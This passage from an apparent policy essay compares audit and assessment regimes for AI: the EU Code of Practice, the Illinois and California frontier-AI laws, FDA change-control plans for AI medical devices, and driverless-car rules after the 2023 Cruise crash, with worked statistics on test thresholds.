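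The final Code came close to this. A developer that signs it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The developer can go without them if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody suitable. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

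The Code also allows an exemption that Soder and Oueslati had not proposed, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. This is sensible for minor updates, which would otherwise overwhelm evaluators. But the developer makes the comparison, so, like an employer in New York, it has a lot of influence over whether an outsider examines its product.

Under the Code, the developer must give external evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the risk and the method, this may include access to a version of the model with few or no safeguards, or to the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. After release, the developer must also give a suitable number of external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to help with monitoring. The developer must not retaliate against them for publishing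 their findings, as long as they follow reasonable conditions.

External evaluators test models, so their findings concern whether a model is safe now. The Code also covers the developer's framework, the document that explains how it manages risk. At least once a year, the developer must assess whether the framework is good enough and whether it is being followed. The Code is right to separate these two questions, but it should not leave both to the developer.

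### Illinois and the developer's own framework

Illinois is the first American state to make frontier developers hire outside auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the bill, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits begin in January 2028. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

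The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has sensible rules on independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may forbid copying or require that the materials be read on the developer's premises.

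The auditor must examine "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its response to incidents. The aim is to control catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. The developer must also review the framework every year and publish a report with each new model.

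The statute requires the auditor to check whether the developer follows its own framework, but not to judge whether the framework is adequate. A developer has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and even a poor approach meets that requirement. Suppose a framework tells staff to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon by asking it 50 multiple-choice questions. The auditor could confirm that staff asked all 50 and recorded the score correctly, then report full compliance even if it thought the test was worthless. The auditor is free to mention those doubts, but the recommendations that the statute asks for concern how to comply better.

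The auditor has no stated duty to test a model or check the developer's results either. The one indirect basis for doing so is Section 10's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section might ask what evidence supports a developer's claim that its model is low-risk. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which considerably limits what the auditor could question.

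The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the audit more broadly. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it describes auditors as examining the risks of models and the measures to reduce them. One provision of the statute gives some support to this reading. A federal law can stand in for the Illinois one only if it requires audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", so the legislators may have intended a more searching audit. But the list of what the auditor must report is narrower, and a developer watching its costs will presumably ask only for what is on the list.

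One item on that list does concern whether the developer can remain safe. The auditor must give a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its commitments and given them the power to do so. A good auditor could use this to ask, for example, who can stop a release and whether they have ever stopped one. The required audit does not cover duties outside Section 10, though some of these would also provide useful evidence, such as the duties to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

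The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. In the bill as the Illinois Senate passed it, violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

This gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises to test its models weekly but tests them monthly can face a penalty, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" faces little risk of one. The duty to publish frameworks helps, because outsiders can criticize a vague one, and a developer that weakens a strong one must publish its reasons within 30 days. Embarrassment will probably matter more than the fines, since $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million.

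### California's optional auditors

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, which the legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The law expressly does not require anyone to hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the arrangement voluntary.

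Designation could still discourage careless audits, because the agency must work out procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. It must consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and conduct that calls the organisation's competence into question. Signing off reports without reading them, as QinetiQ did, would surely count. Illinois requires its auditors to be competent, but the penalties in its law fall on the developer, so an auditor that does careless work risks little beyond its reputation.

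An earlier version of SB 813 came closer to separating compliance from safety. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have created minimum standards for meeting legal requirements and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded them. The enacted law has neither, so the developer and its auditor can largely choose what the audit checks. They have some reason to choose something easy, because a company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit that followed a recognised standard, and the court must treat that audit as relevant, though not conclusive.

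In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose attaching validity conditions to the findings of such audits and never letting a finding cover a developer or brand in general. They also think lawmakers have focused too much on frontier models. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside check.

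### The case for narrow rules

The table sorts the main duties under the three questions. California is missing because nobody there has to use a designated auditor.

| Procedure | Documents and procedures | Safety of the present version | Capacity to remain safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audit | No duty to check the employer's procedures | Auditor calculates impact ratios | No duty |
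| EU internal control | Provider checks its own | Provider checks its own | Provider checks its own |
| EU notified body | Notified body checks | Notified body reviews tests and may run its own | Notified body approves and audits the management system |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer reviews its own framework | External evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Developer reviews its own framework |
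| Illinois audit | Auditor checks compliance | No duty to test | Auditor assesses internal controls |

Narrow, rule-based audits have advantages, which is a reason not to expect every auditor to answer all three questions. The first advantage is that readers can compare the results. Wright and colleagues could compare 386 ratios from different auditors because every auditor had calculated the same thing. If each auditor had written an essay on fairness instead, it would have been hard to notice that suspiciously few of the results were bad.

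Impact ratios are cheap to calculate. They take a table of applicants and some arithmetic, so even a fairly small employer can probably afford them. Having experts study a model's parameters costs far more, and few people can do it well. If a legislature required that for every hiring tool, there would be long queues or superficial work.

Above all, governments can enforce precise rules. Because the law specified what an employer had to do, the Comptroller's staff could find problems that the city had missed. In Illinois, the Attorney General could prove that a developer promised a test and skipped it. Proving that the promised test was inadequate would require expert witnesses on both sides, with few agreed standards to settle their dispute. Precise rules also leave less room for an auditor to be lenient with a paying client.

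Local Law 144's rule for calculating the ratio worked tolerably well, so the law is not a counterexample. Its problem was that employers could decide whether the rule applied to them, and the city rarely checked. More rules would help. The city could make employers declare which tools they use and file every audit in a public register, which it does not have now. Illinois has avoided part of the problem by defining its law's scope by computing power and revenue, since a company can't easily claim to be unsure whether it earned $500 million. From January 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state.

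Illinois could fix the weakness in its audit by requiring the auditor to publish a reasoned opinion on whether the framework is adequate, with no penalty attached to the opinion. The Attorney General would still enforce only what can be proved, and an auditor with doubts about the 50 multiple-choice questions would have to state those doubts in the opinion.

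## AI medical devices and the approval of future changes

Under the EU AI Act, a provider doesn't need a new assessment for a change it planned in the initial assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, has worked out this idea in far more detail. It also spent five years on a more ambitious idea, appraising the company that makes the software and then examining its products less closely.

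Both ideas respond to a difficulty with the American framework for medical devices, which dates from 1976 and suits hardware better than software. A manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is reasonable for a pacemaker, but AI developers improve their software by retraining it on new data, and each retraining could require another application. Waiting for the FDA's decision can also keep a safer version from patients.

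### Appraising the company

The FDA launched its Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, in 2017. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends* (2022) lists the scheme's four stages. The agency would first appraise the company, then decide whether a particular product needed a review before sale. Any such review would be shorter than usual. After the product went on sale, data on its performance in real use would show whether it was still safe and effective.

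*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA's final report on the pilot, lists five "excellence principles" for the appraisal: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. A proactive culture meant, among other things, that a company's programmes should go beyond basic training in standard procedures.

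FDA staff appraised companies in person and remotely. They met staff from software engineering, clinical, customer service and human resources teams, and reviewed the figures each company used to monitor its own work. The companies varied in maturity. Some could show that staff followed the documented procedures. Others could also show which figures they collected to keep a device safe. The most mature could point to specific occasions when they had used those figures to improve a process or a device.

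A company at the top level has given an assessor evidence that it can remain safe. Auditors in New York and Illinois don't have to ask for similar evidence. The FDA found that data on how well a company's processes worked over time were more informative than the written procedures alone.

The agency collected more than 250 of these indicators, many of which overlapped because companies used different words and formulas for similar things. Several, such as how long complaints stay open and how long a company takes to recover from a failed release, would help to tell slow operators from quick ones. Another is a rare attempt to measure foresight: the share of a product's problems that the company had identified before they occurred. If 40 problems came up in a year and 30 were already in the company's risk file, the figure would be 75%.

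### Why the pilot ended

The reason the FDA stressed most was its lack of legal authority. It had only nine participants, because federal law requires special approval before an agency collects identical information from ten or more. It could not compel those nine to provide information beyond what the law already required. They volunteered a lot of information, but in such different forms that the agency struggled to develop a repeatable method from it.

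The FDA also had to run the formal part of the pilot through its "De Novo" process, for new kinds of device with no approved predecessor. When the agency accepts such a device, it sets conditions that later devices of the same kind must meet. Any conditions it wrote for a participant would therefore have applied to competitors it had never appraised. McCarty (2022), in *FDA's pre-cert pilot for SaMD falters over lack of statutory authority*, likewise says that the agency could not legally keep the pilot's results from affecting other applications. Few devices were suitable, and all of them went through the traditional review anyway.

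New powers would not have solved every problem, because the results of the FDA's company appraisals were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The agency had deliberately begun the appraisals without fixed criteria so that it could learn which ones mattered. It also tested a shorter review on old applications, replacing some of the usual software documents with a summary of its appraisal of the company. In July 2019 the agency said that these tests supported the shorter review, as Mulero (2019) reported in *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot*.

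The final report is more guarded. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed report they could examine. A summary in between raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who did not know the appraisal process first-hand. Anyone who appraises an organisation for others should expect the same problem, because readers must either trust the verdict or have enough detail to reach their own.

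The FDA's report was candid about what had gone wrong. Derek Jones was too harsh when he complained on a system safety mailing list, the day after it came out, that it had none of the "key findings" in its title (Jones (2022), in *The FAA [sic] Software Precertification Pilot Program*). But the pilot never tested its most important assumption, that companies with good processes make safer devices. To test it, the agency would have had to score many companies, including bad ones, and follow their products for years, but the pilot had only nine volunteers and no common scoring system.

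### Good companies and unsafe products

One objection to precertification is that a good company can still make an unsafe product. A company might answer complaints within hours and fix faults overnight, but sell a heart monitor for children that it has tested only on adults. The company would do well in the appraisal, but its monitor might miss dangerous heart rhythms in a child.

The FDA conceded much of this. It found that appraising a company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. It was not even ready to say which low-risk devices would need only an appraisal.

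The objection is a decisive reason not to appraise the company instead of testing the product, but a much weaker reason not to do both, which is the position the FDA eventually reached. The agency suggested that an appraisal could cover what a company's products have in common, such as how it controls changes to its code, so that reviewers could concentrate on evidence specific to each device. Regulators of driverless cars have since adopted a similar combination that includes audits of the manufacturer's safety management system.

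### Approving a change in advance

In December 2022, three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave the FDA new authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without applying again, as long as it makes them as the plan specifies. This approach is narrower than the pilot's.

In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA explains what a plan should contain. The current version dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise the guidance for manufacturers in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The guidance makes recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

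Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding on head scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue. The company wants to retrain the software as more hospitals join. Its plan would have three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The company might propose to retrain the model at most twice a year on scans from new hospitals, while keeping the same type of scan and the same intended patients. The company has to state whether people or software will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that the description list only a small number of specific changes that the company can test.

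The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will handle data, retrain the software, evaluate its performance, and release each update, including what it will tell users. For the head-scan software, the protocol might say that two radiologists must agree on whether each test scan shows bleeding, and that the test scans must come from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The company might also promise to release an update only if it can be confident that sensitivity, the share of scans with bleeding that the software flags, is above 90%. The protocol would need a similar limit on false alarms, because software that flagged every scan would have perfect sensitivity but be useless.

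In the *impact assessment*, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests deal with those risks. For example, if one new hospital sends only its most severe cases, the model could get better at finding large bleeds and worse at finding small ones. The company could respond by testing the model separately on small bleeds.

### How a sensitivity floor works

The protocol's statistical details decide how much protection a floor gives. Suppose the company tests an update on 1,000 scans that show bleeding, and the software flags 920. Its measured sensitivity is 92%. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is

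0.92 − 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 0.903,

or 90.3%, so the update passes. If the company had tested 200 scans and flagged 184, the measured sensitivity would still be 92%, but the lower end would fall to about 88.2% and the update would fail. A protocol that required only a measured sensitivity above 90% would have passed both.

The software can also perform badly at one hospital even when its average is good. Of those 1,000 scans, 900 might come from hospitals much like the earlier ones and 100 from a hospital with unusual scanners. If the software flagged 847 of the 900 and 73 of the 100, its overall sensitivity would still be 92%, but it would miss 27% of the bleeds at the hospital with unusual scanners. To catch this, the protocol would have to set a minimum sensitivity for each site or type of scanner.

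Repeated attempts also weaken the floor. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% has about a 3% chance of passing the test on 1,000 scans by luck. If the company trained ten such models and tested each on fresh scans, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one passed. A careful protocol therefore limits the number of attempts or makes the test stricter after each failure.

The manufacturer also has to decide which earlier version to compare an update with. If each update may be up to two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could make the device ten points worse without breaking any rule. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer compares the retrained model with the original device, which prevents this gradual decline.

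The plan for Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, handled this sensibly. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the sets used for training, tuning and testing. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

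### Which changes need a new application

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA considers plans appropriate for changes such as better accuracy, compatibility with more equipment, or improved performance for a group of patients the device already serves. The agency gives hypothetical examples of changes that would and would not qualify.

| Software | The plan covers | A new application is needed for |
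|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within the agreed margin | A claim that the retrained model can predict instability before it begins |
| Analysis of skin lesions | Two more smartphones with good enough cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder, tested as agreed | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
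| Check on the position of feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

Nobody had agreed on how to test the alarm's new ability to predict instability, however useful it sounds. In the stricter ventilator example, the manufacturer made exactly the change it had planned but lost the benefit of the plan because it changed the test. This rule is right because a manufacturer that could choose a new test after seeing the results would probably choose one that its product passes. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks a delay, and the FDA can also seek to seize the device or get a court order against its sale.

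The FDA does not check the test results before each update reaches patients. The manufacturer keeps them in its own records and summarises the changes if it later needs a new approval, but even then the FDA does not intend to reassess whether those changes were adequate. The FDA therefore judges the plan and mostly trusts the manufacturer to follow it, which is the reverse of the Illinois audit.

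The FDA still judges the manufacturer to some extent when it reviews a plan for future changes, though mainly against general rules on quality. For the highest-risk devices, it must refuse the plan if it finds that the manufacturer's methods or facilities break FDA rules on quality systems. For devices that it clears because they resemble one already on sale, it can refuse on these grounds only if the violation is likely to pose a serious risk to health.

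### The record so far

Most manufacturers have not used these plans. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7%) the agency authorised in 2024 had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where retraining an image classifier is a natural use of a plan. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so the share may well have grown since.

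No published study appears to compare recalls between devices with and without plans. The 28 devices from 2024 would be too few to show much. If 5% of AI devices had a recall each year, only one or two recalls a year would be expected among them, and a difference of one could easily be chance. A low number of recalls could also reflect poor monitoring.

The rules on monitoring are less strict than those on testing. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will track harm from each update, how they will notice worse performance in some groups of patients, and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. It also asks whether they have a plan to monitor the device in real use and, if not, why they don't need one. These are good questions, but a manufacturer could answer the last one with a plausible reason for having no monitoring plan.

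In January 2025 the agency proposed broader guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a draft in July 2026. *From Bench to Bedside* explains that the guidance discusses monitoring for "data drift", which happens when the patients or images a device is used on start to differ from those its developers trained it on.

### Changes nobody planned

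An outsider can learn a good deal from a predetermined change control plan about how a manufacturer will handle the changes it foresees, but much less about how it will handle others. Suppose a scanner company updates its software, the images become slightly smoother, and another manufacturer's head-scan software begins to miss small bleeds. That manufacturer has changed nothing, so it runs none of the tests in its protocol, and someone there has to notice the problem without them.

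Even if the company notices the problem, it may not be able to fix it quickly. Returning to an earlier version won't help, because that version would also perform poorly on the smoother images. The company can warn hospitals or tell them to stop using the software. But if the fix is a significant change outside the plan, such as a new way of processing images, the company will probably have to apply to the FDA and wait. A company that foresaw the problem could have included the fix in its plan and released it as soon as it passed the tests.

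Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from fixed answers, will make unplanned changes more common. Many of these devices will run on another company's model, and the supplier may update it after the device goes on sale (National Law Review, *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, 2026). The manufacturer can't describe a modification in advance if the supplier decides what it will be. But the manufacturer could promise to repeat a fixed set of tests whenever the model changes, as long as the supplier gives notice.

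The FDA published a discussion paper on these devices on 18 August 2026 and is taking comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and sets no requirements. It describes a "competency assessment" loosely inspired by the training and evaluation of physicians (FDA (2026)) and raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own (National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026)). That would be reasonable only for manufacturers that monitor well, so the FDA would again need a way to identify them.

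The FDA's Pre-Cert program tried to assess whether a company would notice and fix any kind of problem, which is the right question to ask about unforeseen change. But the FDA ended the program before it had a tested way to measure this or the legal power to act on the results.

Even with both, its indicators would need care, because a company could raise its foresight score by listing every conceivable problem in its risk file and doing nothing about most of them. The Nimrod's hot-air duct would have counted as a success on that measure, because it was listed as Hazard H73 before the fire.

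## Driverless cars, from the Cruise crash to the 2026 UN regulation

Driverless cars are harder to test than head-scan software. A company can run the software on 1,000 scans that show bleeding and count how many it misses, but fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without one, whether or not the cars are safe enough. Assessors therefore need other evidence as well. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules under which much of that evidence comes from examining the manufacturer. Less than three years earlier, a crash in San Francisco had exposed serious failures in both a driverless car and the company running it.

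### How many miles would be enough

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash on every mile, and the miles are independent of one another. The probability of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find how high *p* could be before a clean record became surprising, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

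*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* independent trials with no event, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The telephone company's 30,000 harmless conversations gave a limit of 1 in 10,000 by the same rule.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need them to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate per mile). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour covers about 22 million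 miles a year, so this would take about twelve and a half years.

Matching the American average would be a modest achievement, because that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If one death occurred, the distance needed to show it would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

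Larger fleets have made these numbers easier to reach. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Injuries and minor collisions are also much more common than deaths, so a company can measure their rates sooner.

The calculation assumes that the car stays the same for all the miles, but Waymo drove its 127 million with many versions of its software. Discarding the earlier miles after every update would be too strict, since most updates change little. But someone still has to justify which earlier miles count as evidence for the current version, and more driving can't replace that justification.

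### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then set off again towards the side of the road, reached nearly 8 miles an hour, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

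After the crash, Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to study the car, and Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, to study the company. Both worked for Cruise, so they were not fully independent, but their findings, published in January 2024, were critical enough of Cruise to be believable.

Exponent found the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software also treated it as minor, and after a minor collision the car was supposed to clear the road by pulling over. The woman's legs were in view of a side camera, but the software did not keep track of her after the impact. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

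Pulling over after a collision is usually the right response, because a taxi that stops in traffic creates new dangers. It was dangerous in this crash because a person was trapped under the stopped car. To find the fault beforehand, a tester would have had to think of that situation and check what the car did next.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that, without the correction, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had by then driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. The chance of driving that far without such a crash is e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 61%, if one happens every 10 million miles, and about 95% if one happens every 100 million. So even with the fault, Cruise's fleet would probably have driven 5 million miles without such a crash.

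### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise failed in a different way after the crash. On 3 October its staff met the mayor's office, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Nobody from Cruise mentioned in those meetings that the car had dragged the woman, although Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees, some of them senior, already knew.

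Cruise planned to play the video and let officials see for themselves. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly or at all. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and received the full video ten days later, after learning of the dragging from another agency. Cruise gave reporters an account that left out the dragging.

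Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.

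On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were not safe for the public to share the road with and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, suspended Cruise's permit the same day. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

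The two failures deserve separate judgements. Any manufacturer could have missed the fault in the car, and Cruise had a correction ready about five weeks after the crash. It did better at noticing and repairing the defect than Meta did with its account-recovery tool. But by withholding the worst fact about the crash, Cruise prevented anyone outside the company from deciding whether its other cars should stay on the road in the meantime. Those cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for three weeks with the same fault.

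### What the permits had examined

Less than two months before the crash, the Commission had voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, mainly because driverless cars had got in the way of fire crews. About a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

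The DMV relied largely on the company's own statements when it granted a permit. A manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe. It also had to describe the roads and conditions the cars were built for, give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the cars, and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The Commission required regular data on operations and a plan for protecting passengers, but left the safety of the vehicle mostly to the DMV.

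Neither permit required an outsider to assess a safety case or audit the company's safety management system. In the terms used for the AI laws, the permits were mainly documentation checks. Regulators could suspend a permit, and the DMV did, but that power depended on what companies reported. An assessor might have learned something useful by asking Cruise in September 2023 who would brief the regulators after a serious crash and who would check the briefing against the facts.

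### The UN rules and their legal force

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle standards, adopted the new rules as two parallel texts with a shared technical core, because countries regulate cars in two ways. Some approve each type of vehicle before sale. Others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and regulators intervene afterwards. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview written shortly before adoption, explains how the texts differ.

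| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Examples of users | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal force | Binding on countries that apply it | A template that each country may turn into law |
| Who reviews the safety case | The authority that approves vehicles | An assessor, depending on the country |
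| Recognition abroad | Participating countries accept one another's approvals | Each country decides for itself |

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. It applies to systems that do all the driving in stated conditions, including those that hand control back to a person when the conditions end. Driver aids such as lane keeping fall under other rules.

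The UN regulation is not in force yet, so nobody can say how well it works. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and starts a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

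The template has no legal force by itself in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 Agreement is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the template, and to give written reasons if it cannot. NHTSA has so far opened a consultation, running until July 2027, on updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and safety management systems among the topics.

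### What the authority assesses

A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A fixed test of 50 manoeuvres would be cheap and its results comparable between companies, but a manufacturer could tune its software to pass it, and it would almost certainly miss a fault that shows up once in 10 million miles.

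The safety management system must cover the whole life of the driving system, and UN News says it is audited. The EU was already moving in this direction, as the preamble to its 2022 rules on automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, mentions a safety management system and the reporting of data from cars in use.

The safety case must show that the system drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objected in comments to NHTSA that this comparison is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it. This is a serious weakness, because one manufacturer might compare its cars with an alert driver who brakes within a second and another with the average driver in an insurer's records, and both could claim to meet the standard.

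In a safety case, the manufacturer also has to state the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is built for. The case applies only within those conditions. If it covers only dry motorways, a good record there does not show that the system can drive safely in snow.

Within those boundaries, the assessor has to judge whether the manufacturer has considered enough situations. The forum's experts wrote a guidance document for this, which adds no new duties. A European Commission proposal for the document, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors judge coverage by the driving environment, the skills the car needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, taken together. Under the proposal, no single one of these is enough. For example, a manufacturer could test a car on every type of junction in a city and still leave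 out what happens after a collision at one of them.

The assessor may also run confirmatory tests. Another of the Commission's proposals would let an assessor choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and test inside the stated conditions, at their edge or beyond them. This could have been a powerful check on Cruise. If the company had claimed that its cars respond safely to any collision, the assessor could have put a dummy under a stationary car on a test track to see whether the car moved, though only if the assessor had thought of that scenario.

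### Whether the tests deserve belief

Manufacturers will do much of their testing in simulation, because a computer can run a million near-collisions without endangering anyone. But the results are reliable only if the simulation closely matches reality. If a virtual car stops from 30 miles an hour in 12 metres on a wet road and the real one needs 16, the car could pass every simulated test and still be dangerous. The rules therefore require virtual tools and other test environments to meet credibility criteria, and manufacturers must combine simulation with track tests and driving on real roads.

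Some of the guidance on evidence is demanding. The European Commission proposed that test participants should resemble the expected users in behaviour and skill, and should not all be engineers. It also wanted to encourage manufacturers to justify the number of participants with a calculation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed that manufacturers should analyse the root cause of any collision during testing. If the driving system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with the cause.

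Elsewhere, the drafters' proposals of April 2026, as recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, are less demanding. For tests of how a car falls back to a safe state, the Commission's revised wording drops references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and instead asks for reasons for the choice. Laboratories would not need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the usual international standard for testing laboratories, although assessors may treat it as relevant. This flexibility is defensible because the technology varies so much between companies, but it makes the assessment depend more on the assessor's skill.

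Newer designs make that job harder. Some developers now use a single AI model for everything from interpreting camera images to choosing where to steer. In a paper for a meeting in October 2026, Japan noted that such systems may be cheaper to deploy and more flexible, but that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause (summarized by GlobalAutoRegs). Exponent could trace the Cruise car's movement to one wrong classification, but a single large model may have no such step to find, which would make it harder to check a manufacturer's claim that it has corrected the root cause.

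### After the cars are on the road

Manufacturers must record safety-relevant data in the car, monitor how their systems perform in service and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting in the draft template: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. It also asked NHTSA to collect the number of miles driven with the system engaged. A regulator can conclude almost nothing from crash counts alone, because ten crashes in 100,000 miles is a far worse record than ten in 100 million.

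Monitoring can partly avoid the problem of rare events by counting precursors to crashes, such as near misses. If hard braking at close range happens once in 10,000 miles, a fleet will record about 100 cases in a million miles, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. Measuring the death rate as precisely takes billions of miles.

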